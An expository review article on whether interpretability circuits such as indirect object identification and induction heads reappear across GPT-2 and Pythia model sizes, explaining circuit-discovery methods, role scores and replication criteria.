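# Replication of task circuits across model sizes in GPT-2 and Pythia

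## What does it mean for a circuit to reappear in a larger model?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computation of neural networks. In language models, they often look for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out one task. One standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with the right name, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family at about 1.5 billion parameters, was more than 95% accurate even after pruning had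 silenced the attention heads in 20 of its 48 layers. High accuracy in both models doesn't show whether they find the name in the same way.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that finding a circuit takes a lot of work and that the available methods become harder to apply reliably as models grow. If findings from small models carry over, researchers can work out a mechanism in a small model, where it is easier, and then look for the same one in a large model. Otherwise, they have to investigate every model from scratch.

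### The parts of a circuit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 and similar models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. Researchers usually measure success on IOI by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

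Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only the heads can move information about an earlier "John" to a later position. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to them), then copies a transformed version of what it finds there into the current position's stream. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

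A circuit's nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small to 26 heads. In outline, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

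To learn whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they overwrite its output and see how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on a different sentence. Wang and colleagues found that zero worked poorly, perhaps because later components rely on the usual output of earlier ones. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps what such sentences have in common and removes the information about which name was repeated.

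Faithfulness turns the same idea on a whole circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, run the model on the normal sentence but feed every edge outside the circuit with activity from a corrupted one, in which Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. If the circuit still yields "Mary", it is faithful. A common way to put a number on this is

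faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (whole model − corrupted),

where each term is a score on the task, such as the logit difference. Suppose the whole model scores 3, the fully corrupted model −3, and the circuit alone 1.8. The faithfulness is then 4.8 / 6, or 0.8. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.

A high faithfulness score means that the circuit suffices for the task. The score doesn't measure how the circuit works, so faithful circuits in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL could work quite differently.

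### Two families of models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages from February 2019, smallest model first. EleutherAI, an open research group, built Pythia for studies of this kind, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. The layer and head counts for GPT-2 below come from *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). Head width is the size of the residual stream divided by the number of heads per layer.

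| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Head width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 720 | 64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 64 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
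| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 |

Larger GPT-2 models always have more layers and more heads, but larger Pythia models sometimes don't. Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 heads in all, which is a third of the number in Pythia-410M and fewer even than in Pythia-160M. Its heads are also four times as wide as those in either smaller model. If a role takes six heads in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-1B, the reason may simply be that Pythia-1B has fewer, wider heads. Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-1.4B, or Pythia-2.8B with Pythia-6.9B, partly avoids this problem because the models in each pair have the same number of layers and heads and differ only in width.

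GPT-2 and Pythia are useful for this comparison because anyone can download their weights, which gives researchers the internal access they need for ablation. Each family also keeps the same general design as its models get larger. EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, so a difference between two sizes cannot come from their training data. GPT-2 lacks this control. Each GPT-2 model also has only one published checkpoint, while each Pythia model has 154, which let researchers follow a circuit as it forms.

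The Pythia models are well but not perfectly controlled for comparing sizes. The learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Each model also began from its own random weights, so differences between one small and one large model can come from chance as well as size. Additional training runs from other seeds help separate these causes, but EleutherAI's original suite had none.

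Comparisons between the families need more care because their layers are wired differently. Pythia-160M has the same layout as GPT-2 small, and most of its extra parameters are in a separate matrix for producing the logits. But in Pythia the heads and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the output of those heads, whereas in GPT-2 it does. Some edges that exist in one family are therefore missing from the other, regardless of training.

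### Why head 9.6 has no counterpart by number

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small are name-mover heads. Checking whether head 9.6 of GPT-2 medium also moves names would not be a meaningful test of replication, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so shuffling the twelve heads of layer 9 would not change the model's behavior. Which of them becomes a name mover depends on the random starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) notes that there is no reason to expect the numbers to match even between two models of the same design trained on the same data.

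The layer number does mean something, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. Still, layer 9 lies three quarters of the way up GPT-2 small and less than a fifth of the way up GPT-2 XL. Relative depth looks like the obvious repair, but it is only a loose guide. Trott measured attention to the preceding token in nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M. Even in the 14M model the strongest such heads settled in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and agreement between sizes was weaker still. (Trott measured where heads attend, and did not test what they contribute to the prediction.)

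Shao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to predict the important components of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from those of the 1-billion-parameter version, on six tasks including IOI. A heuristic based on depth did no better than random assignment on any task. For each task, they also trained a mapping on the other five. This beat chance on all six tasks, though only modestly on IOI, with 0.31 against 0.25 on a measure that averages faithfulness over circuit sizes. Llama belongs to neither family in the table, but the numbering problem is not specific to Llama.

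Researchers have to compare circuits across model sizes by what their attention heads do. They assign a head its role by path patching, which tests what the head influences, and by scoring it on typical behaviours such as copying names.

### Four claims

Once heads have roles, the statement that a circuit "reappears" can still mean several things. It helps to separate four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

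1. The same behaviour. Both models prefer "Mary" to "John".
2. The same head roles. Both contain, say, S-inhibition heads and name-mover heads, wherever these sit and however many there are.
3. The same connections between roles. In both, the S-inhibition heads act on the name-mover heads, and take their own input from heads that detect the repetition.
4. The same computation inside each role. If the S-inhibition heads of one model pass on where the repeated name stands, those of the other do too, and do not pass on which name it is instead.

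Trott distinguishes five ways circuits can correspond: function, position, timing in training, relations to other components, and location in weight space. Function and relations roughly match the claims about roles and connections. Trott requires only that function match and treats the other four as further grounds for confidence. This seems right at least for position, since a name-mover head can sit deeper in the model and still do the same job.

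Two induction heads can have the same behaviour and role but take their input from different kinds of head, so a weaker claim of replication can hold while a stronger one fails. Given a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its score as the next word. Usually it depends on a previous-token head, which records at "Potter" that the word before it was "Harry". The induction head then looks for a position where the recorded word matches the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence of a second route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second "Harry" back to the first and copies its position. The induction head uses that position to attend to the token that follows it. Classifying heads by their attention patterns alone would miss the difference between these routes. The second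 route also relies on GPT-2 writing each token's position into the residual stream. Pythia encodes position inside the attention step, so it is hard to see how the route could exist there in the same form.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence for any of the stronger claims. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer. A set qualifies if replacing its heads' outputs with those from a sentence with a different answer changes the model's answer to match in more than 90% of cases. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while five models of the same architecture, trained from different seeds, each need two. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Accuracy does not reveal the difference in the number of heads, though the heads may well have the same roles in all six models.

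The opposite mistake is to treat any difference in wiring as a difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, some using common words and others rare words. Circuits from the same model had visibly different edges, but edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70M parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Each search had apparently picked one of several interchangeable sets of edges. Because searches of a single model can return such different edges, a mismatch between two models' edge lists is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. The third claim is therefore about connections between roles rather than individual edges.

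The claim that two models perform the same computation is the hardest to pin down, because the answer depends on the level of detail used to describe them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that had learned to add on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some turn the two numbers into angles and add the angles. Others average two points on a circle, which requires different steps afterwards. Networks switch sharply between these methods as their width and attention strength vary, so changing a model's size can, at least in a toy setting, change its algorithm without changing its behaviour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined both kinds of network and found that they share a more abstract scheme, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers and the network combines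 the groups to single one out. The methods that the earlier paper treated as two algorithms are therefore one algorithm at this more abstract level. A claim that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL perform the same computation can be tested only if it specifies the level of detail.

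## How do researchers test whether two model sizes run the same circuit?

Researchers first search for the circuit in each model separately, because head numbers in one model don't correspond to those in the other. They then group the heads they find by role. Finally, they measure whether heads with those roles affect one another in the same way in both models. Tigges and colleagues carried out all three steps on Pythia, and most of the details below follow their version.

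### Finding the circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, the method behind the original IOI circuit. It measures how much one head (the sender) matters to the answer by way of chosen later components (the receivers). It needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the detail under study, here which name is the right answer. For each pair, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
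2. Run it on the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Record what the receivers would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the receivers set to those recorded values, and see how far the logit difference moves.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops the sender from affecting the receivers through them, so the result reflects the direct connection. The search then works backwards from the logits, which are the first receivers. This first round identifies the heads that write the answer. Those heads become the receivers in the next round, which identifies the heads that influence them, and so on.

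Path patching takes much more compute in larger models because every head must be tested as the sender in every round. GPT-2 XL has over eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small, and each run is slower. Researchers must also decide which heads to keep after each round. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied path patching to GPT-2 medium and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, about eight of its 384. The same rule would keep three heads per stage in GPT-2 small and 24 in GPT-2 XL, whatever the models were doing, so it can show which roles exist but would be a poor way to count the heads that fill them. Like Wang and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues patched only paths between heads and let the MLPs recompute, so MLPs never appear as steps in these circuits. This omission matters more for greater-than comparison,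 where late MLPs do much of the computation.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the complete graph of heads, MLPs and edges, and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, by feeding that edge activity from a corrupted sentence. It then measures how far the predictions of the reduced graph H lie from those of the full model G, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The edge goes for good if

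D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On greater-than comparison in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC runs the model separately for each edge, and the number of edges grows much faster than the number of heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M and 80,581 in Pythia-410M. The larger model has seven times as many edges but fewer than three times as many heads. Their 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-hours each.

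The results also depend heavily on the settings. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the logit difference as its measure, it missed the heads that work against the right answer. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each Pythia model separately, and found that moving to the next value they had tried, about two and a half times higher or lower, changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. A two- to threefold difference in size between two models' circuits could therefore come from the choice of threshold alone.

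To study training as well as size, Tigges and colleagues needed circuits for four tasks at each of 154 checkpoints, or more than 600 circuits per model. ACDC would have been far too slow, so they turned to a method that estimates the importance of all edges at once. Its basic form is edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against ACDC. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

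score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v).

The gradient measures how fast the loss (here, the task score with its sign reversed) would change if the input of v changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change estimates the effect of patching the edge. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute this estimate for every edge in the model.

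The estimate can be far off, because the slope at one point may not hold over the whole change. Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects of patching only weakly matched the true effects (R² = 0.27) in a small transformer completing Python documentation. They recommended using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead improves the gradient estimate. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several inputs blended from the corrupted and clean sentences, so an edge can still get a high score even if its gradient is near zero at the clean sentence. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but the number of runs still doesn't grow with the size of the model.

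Tigges and colleagues scored every edge with EAP-IG and added edges in order of absolute score, which lets in harmful edges as well as helpful ones. They used binary search, starting with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges, to find the fewest top-ranked edges that met their 80% target. Other selections can meet it with fewer edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) points out that scores of this kind ignore which other edges are present. Its method optimises all the edges together, and it found IOI circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness.

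EAP-IG has two weaknesses that affect size comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8. Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to the number of edges ACDC had kept for their copying task. In the models above 160M, it then recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC. They attribute this to taking the top-ranked edges one by one, which can leave edges that connect to nothing. Tigges and colleagues grew their circuits until they reached the target, which guards against circuits that don't work. However, a circuit may then be large because the method ranked its edges badly, and how badly it ranks them can differ between models.

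A circuit that recovers 80% of a model's performance may leave out heads that matter. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive test for completeness exists. If duplicate-token heads are missing from a small model's circuit, the model may lack them, or they may contribute to the performance that the circuit doesn't recover.

Faithfulness figures from different papers are also hard to compare because some researchers keep only the edges that the search selected, while others keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second practice raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

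### Giving the heads roles

According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, the main drawback of the automated methods is that they return nodes and edges without showing what the nodes do. Within one model, researchers can compare two such circuits by counting shared edges or by running one task's circuit on the other task. Two model sizes have no edges in common, so neither comparison works between them. Researchers instead need scores that can be computed for any head in any model.

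Tigges and colleagues took five such scores from earlier work:

| Role | What the score measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover head | Copy score: the share of names that the head would put among the five likeliest next tokens if it attended only to that name | Above 10% |
| Copy-suppression head | The share of the head's effect on ordinary text that comes from lowering the scores of words it attends to | Above 10% |
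| Induction head | In a sequence that occurs twice, the average attention from a token's second occurrence to the token after its first | Above average |
| Duplicate-token head | In the same kind of sequence, the average attention from a token's second occurrence to its first | Above average |
| Successor head | The share of numbers, days and months for which the head raises the next item ("Friday" after "Thursday") above all others in the list | None |

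The copy and succession scores come from the head's weights alone. Each head has a fixed transformation that turns what it reads at a position into what it writes. For the copy score, the researcher takes the residual stream at a name just after the first layer's MLP, applies that transformation and converts the result into logits. The succession score works similarly with numbers, days and months. Both scores show what a head would write if it attended to the word, but not whether it ever does.

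The induction and duplicate-token scores measure where a head attends, not what it outputs, so a head can score well on them and still contribute nothing to the prediction.

The copy-suppression score is more demanding, since it covers both where the head attends and what it writes. The researcher strips the head's output from each attended word down to the part that lowers that same word's logit. They also keep only the 5% of attended words that the model was already most inclined to predict, and replace the rest with averages. If the model's predictions on web text hardly change, the head was doing little besides copy suppression. The score is

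1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head replaced by its average),

where D is the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

Tigges and colleagues concede that such cut-offs can be arbitrary, and rely on applying the same ones throughout. The ten per cent cut-off for the copy test is low, since a head passes if it would promote one name in ten. The successor score has no cut-off because they summed it over all the heads in the circuit and tracked the total through training, rather than using it to classify heads.

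S-inhibition heads have no score of this kind, because their function is to redirect the attention of the name-mover heads. Tigges and colleagues first used path patching to find the heads that influence the name movers. They then ablated the information about the repeated name's position while preserving the information about its identity. They counted a head as an S-inhibition head if this ablation lowered the logit difference, reduced the name movers' attention to the correct name and increased their attention to the repeated one. This is better evidence than the scores because it tests what kind of information a head passes on and how the name movers use it.

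### Testing the connections with three ratios

Finding the same roles in two models leaves open whether the heads are connected in the same way. Tigges and colleagues measured this at three points in the IOI circuit, working backwards:

1. With the logits as receivers, how much of the effect comes from name-mover and copy-suppression heads?
2. With the name-mover heads as receivers, how much comes from S-inhibition heads?
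3. With the S-inhibition heads as receivers, how much comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

At each point they path patched all the attention heads that could affect the receivers and computed

ratio = total absolute effect of the classified heads / total absolute effect of all heads.

Because the measurement starts from every head in the model, the ratios don't inherit the weaknesses of EAP-IG.

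The following invented numbers give the direct contributions of heads to the logit difference in two imaginary models. A positive number means that the head's contribution favours the right name.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two name-mover heads | +1.2, +0.6 | +0.5, +0.4 |
| Two copy-suppression heads | +0.4, −0.5 | −0.8, −1.0 |
| Unclassified heads that help | +0.5 in total | +0.9 in total |
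| Unclassified heads that harm | −0.4 in total | none |
| Absolute effect of classified heads | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Absolute effect of all heads | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Ratio | 75% | 75% |
| Net effect of classified heads | +1.7 | −0.9 |

Both models get a ratio of 75%. In model A, the classified heads favour the right name by a wide margin. In model B, they favour the wrong one, and the unclassified heads only just cancel them out, so the model could answer correctly only with help from its MLPs. The ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, because a head that harms the answer counts as explained just as much as one that helps.

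The ratio uses absolute values because a copy-suppression head is part of the mechanism even when it lowers the correct name's logit, and because signed effects can cancel. In model B, the signed effects of all the heads add up to zero, so the ratio would have a denominator of zero. The absolute effects appear in the paper's appendix, but its main text gives a stricter rule, under which a head qualified only if ablating it lowered the logit difference. If the harmful heads counted as unclassified, model A would score 2.2 / 3.6, or 61%, and model B 0.9 / 3.6, or 25%. How well a published ratio measures the contribution of helpful heads therefore depends on which rule produced it.

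The third ratio's test for membership is also a problem. Most heads in a large model pay almost no attention to earlier copies of a token, so the average induction score is close to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B have an induction score of 0.5 and the rest have 0.01. The average is then just under 0.02, so a head that gives 3% of its attention to the right place would score above average and pass. Tigges and colleagues also inspected the attention patterns by hand, which should remove some of these heads. Still, once a head passes, the numerator includes its whole effect on the S-inhibition heads, even any part unrelated to induction.

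A ratio built this way also rises with the number of heads that pass. If a third of all heads had above-average scores and effects were spread evenly, the ratio would be about 33% even if the scores were meaningless. Most of the ratios in Pythia are above 50%, but judging whether that is high requires knowing what a random group of the same number of heads would have scored. Tigges and colleagues designed the ratios to follow one model through training, where this matters less. A constant inflation would do little harm there, because a fall in the ratio would still indicate that unfamiliar heads had taken over. But the inflation may differ between models of different sizes.

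A high ratio shows that heads that pass the role tests account for most of the attention heads' influence at that step. This is good evidence that a large model does not rely mainly on unfamiliar heads. It is weaker evidence that the familiar heads do the same job in both models, especially for the third ratio.

### Same sign, clear of zero, and better than a control

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used a different criterion. They studied how a model labels a new sentence after seeing a few examples labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", in three language models from different developers, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which each have three to four billion parameters. They count a link as replicated in another model if

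- the same intervention changes the result in the same direction,
- the interval of uncertainty around the effect excludes zero, and
- a matched control, such as ablating equally many random heads from the same layers, stays within noise.

They don't require effects of equal size, and the effects they accepted differ by up to a factor of three.

The heads that Gao and Gao call readers attend to the labels of earlier examples of the right class and copy them. In Qwen, ablating 20 readers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.74 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), which roughly halves the odds of the right answer. Ablating 20 random heads changed this difference by 0.02. In Llama, ablating the readers lowered it by 0.56 (interval 0.12 to 1.01), and ablating random heads made no difference. The role therefore replicates, though the estimate for Llama is much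 less certain. Gao and Gao chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured their effect on a fresh set, so that heads that had looked important by luck would not inflate the result.

In Qwen, ablating the duplicate-token heads on prompts with repeated labels made the right label less likely, as the proposed circuit predicts. In SmolLM3, the same ablation made it more likely, so Gao and Gao concluded that they had established this link's effect on behaviour only in Qwen. Under a ratio of absolute effects, which ignore direction, the SmolLM3 result would have counted as evidence for the link.

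The rule sets no lower limit on the size of an effect. The factor of three describes what Gao and Gao observed, and they didn't set it as a maximum. With enough prompts, even a tiny effect has an interval that excludes zero, so a link could count as replicated even if another route accounted for nearly all of the step in the second model. The ratios of Tigges and colleagues help here because they measure how much of a step the known heads account for. The two approaches complement each other. A signed effect with an interval and a random-head control would establish that a link exists, and a ratio would show how much else feeds into the same step.

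Either approach can miss a role if researchers look at heads only one at a time. Gao and Gao ablated each of 288 heads in the upper layers of Llama individually, and none changed the result by more than about 0.12. They then ablated together the 24 heads that seemed to suppress the right answer most. This raised the margin in favour of the right label by 1.90, compared with 0.12 when they ablated 24 random heads. A larger model may also spread a role over more heads, each with a smaller effect, so researchers who discard weak heads could wrongly conclude that the role has disappeared.

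## Do induction heads appear at every size?

Evidence for induction heads is broader than for any other head role. Researchers have found heads that behave like induction heads in all four sizes of GPT-2 and in seven sizes of Pythia, from 70M to 6.9B. They know less about whether these heads are wired the same way in small and large models. The heads also seem to matter less for some tasks as models grow.

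### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Suppose a model reads "fox lamp seven fox". If the pattern repeats, the next word is "lamp". A previous-token head, in an earlier layer than the induction head, marks each position with the word before it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | fox | lamp | seven | fox |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | follows "fox" | follows "lamp" | follows "seven" |

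A head's attention weights come from comparing a query, which it computes at the current position, with a key at each position it can attend to. The mechanism then takes three steps:

1. The previous-token head attends from each word to the one before it and copies that word's identity forward. The stream at position 2 now holds two facts, that the word here is "lamp" and that the word before it was "fox".
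2. At position 4, the induction head computes its query from the current word, "fox". It computes its keys from the marks, so position 2 matches best and gets most of the attention.
3. The head copies the word it finds at position 2 into the stream at position 4, which raises the logit of "lamp".

The second step depends only on what came before "lamp", not on "lamp" itself, so the same two heads can continue any repeated pair, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

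One ordinary layer isn't enough to form an induction head. In the first layer, the key at position 2 can reflect "lamp" but not the preceding "fox", because no head has yet moved information between positions. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by blending each position's key with the previous position's, which supplies the information a previous-token head would otherwise provide. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in using earlier text that comes with induction heads, which ordinary one-layer models never show. Two-layer models with blended keys showed it earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models.

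In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct check on two-layer models without MLPs. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with an ideal one that always attends exactly one word back. This recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the word after an exact match, or to the first word of the text) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches two words long added another 10%. The two-head account therefore explains nearly all of the first head's effect but leaves about a quarter of the second's unexplained, even in a very small model.

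### Evidence from models of up to 13 billion parameters

Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues later looked for them in 34 of their own models, none from the GPT-2 or Pythia families. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. A "full-scale" series ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

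"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by behaviour, because tracing the wiring was too hard in models with MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head has to attend to the token due next and raise its logit. Because the tokens are random, a head is unlikely to pass by having memorised common phrases. A head that meets this definition has the right role, in the terms used earlier, but the definition does not specify which heads supply its input.

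Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied developed induction heads. The heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models). In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, so the 500th token typically got about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. The final difference was about the same in models of every size.

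The evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is weaker for larger models. In the small models, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 ablations in all, and removing induction heads greatly reduced the models' use of earlier text. They ran no such ablations on the full-scale series. The compute needed to ablate every head grows by a factor of about 21 for every tenfold increase in parameters. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, so two changes that seem simultaneous may not be. They describe their evidence for large models as correlational and note that larger models have more heads, and that other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might form in the same window and cause much of the improvement.

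Induction heads also differ between sizes in ways the definition doesn't capture. In the small models without MLPs, they form in the last layer, while in the 24- and 40-layer models most are in the first half of the layers. Some in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy literally. One passes the test on random tokens but also attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in its English or French version. Another attends from lines such as "June grape: 1" to earlier lines that fit the same pattern of categories.

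### Induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia

In another comment on the Anthropic paper, Tom Lieberum gave an early example from a large model, identifying head 21.20 in GPT-2 XL as an apparent induction head. When a paragraph appeared twice, virtually every token in the second copy attended to the token that came after its match in the first copy.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) provide the broadest comparison in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They scored every head in 12 models: the four GPT-2 models, seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, and Llama 2 7B. They used the induction score described earlier, on random sequences of 50 tokens that repeat once. Scores were similar at all sizes, though the best head's score rose slightly with size and the average for the top 2% of heads fell slightly. Induction heads were generally in the early to middle layers.

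Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, reports similar results for eight small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's OPT families. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 (Pythia-70M) and 0.978 (Pythia-160M), while a random head would score about 0.011. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which uses a different kind of search, reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in a 124M GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

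Because these scores measure only attention, Saldaña Ulloa also ablated each model's best induction head and compared the drop in copying performance with the drop from ablating each of 24 random heads. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing the induction head did more damage than removing any of the random heads. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not statistically significant, perhaps only because GPT-2 has several induction heads and removing one matters little. Heads do seem able to offset one another, since *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, reports that some heads in Pythia-160M strengthened as others weakened. Even so, the causal evidence in GPT-2 is weaker than the attention scores suggest. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head, so induction heads are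 probably not the only components needed for copying.

How these heads are connected has been studied less. Attention scores can't distinguish the mechanism above from GPT-2's second route, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first occurrence. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in Pythia's copying circuits, 85–100% of the mechanism in which previous-token heads feed induction heads belongs to the core that appears regardless of which words the search used. This is some evidence for the same connection between the two types of head in Pythia models up to 1.4B, but it doesn't cover the larger ones.

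Model size may not determine whether induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of 50M, 125M and 350M parameters and also examined Pythia models. Batch size and the length of the training passages predicted when the heads would form, and adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction. The training text mattered more. When passages were 16 tokens or shorter, the heads never formed, perhaps because such short passages rarely contain a repeated pair. In further models trained on artificial text, the heads also failed to form if a repeated word was followed by the same next word only 10% of the time. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so on this account every one with at least two layers should develop induction heads.

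### The disagreement over Pythia-160M

Contrary to other findings, Venkatesh (2026) reports in *Architecture, Not Scale* that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, although Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B do. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia-160M copies almost perfectly, but the two studies used different prompts and measures.

| | Venkatesh | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
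| What repeats before the answer | One token | Five tokens |
| Choice of tokens | Random tokens | Random lowercase whole words |
| Measure | Loss on the right token, compared with chance | How often the right token ranks first |
| Pythia-160M | 7.67 nats worse than chance | At least 92.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.85 nats better than chance | At least 92.9% |

In Venkatesh's prompts, a token A appears once, followed by B, then appears again at the end after some other tokens. The model should predict B. Pythia-160M's loss was 7.67 nats worse than chance, so it typically gave B about 1/2,100 of the probability that a random guess would.

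The choice of measure can't explain the conflict. If chance means giving every token equal probability, the top-ranked token always has at least that probability, so the loss on it is never worse than chance. If Pythia-160M had ranked B first on 92.9% of Venkatesh's prompts, its loss on the other 7.1% would have to average at least 108 nats worse than chance, which is not credible. Either Pythia-160M fails on most of these prompts or something went wrong in the measurement.

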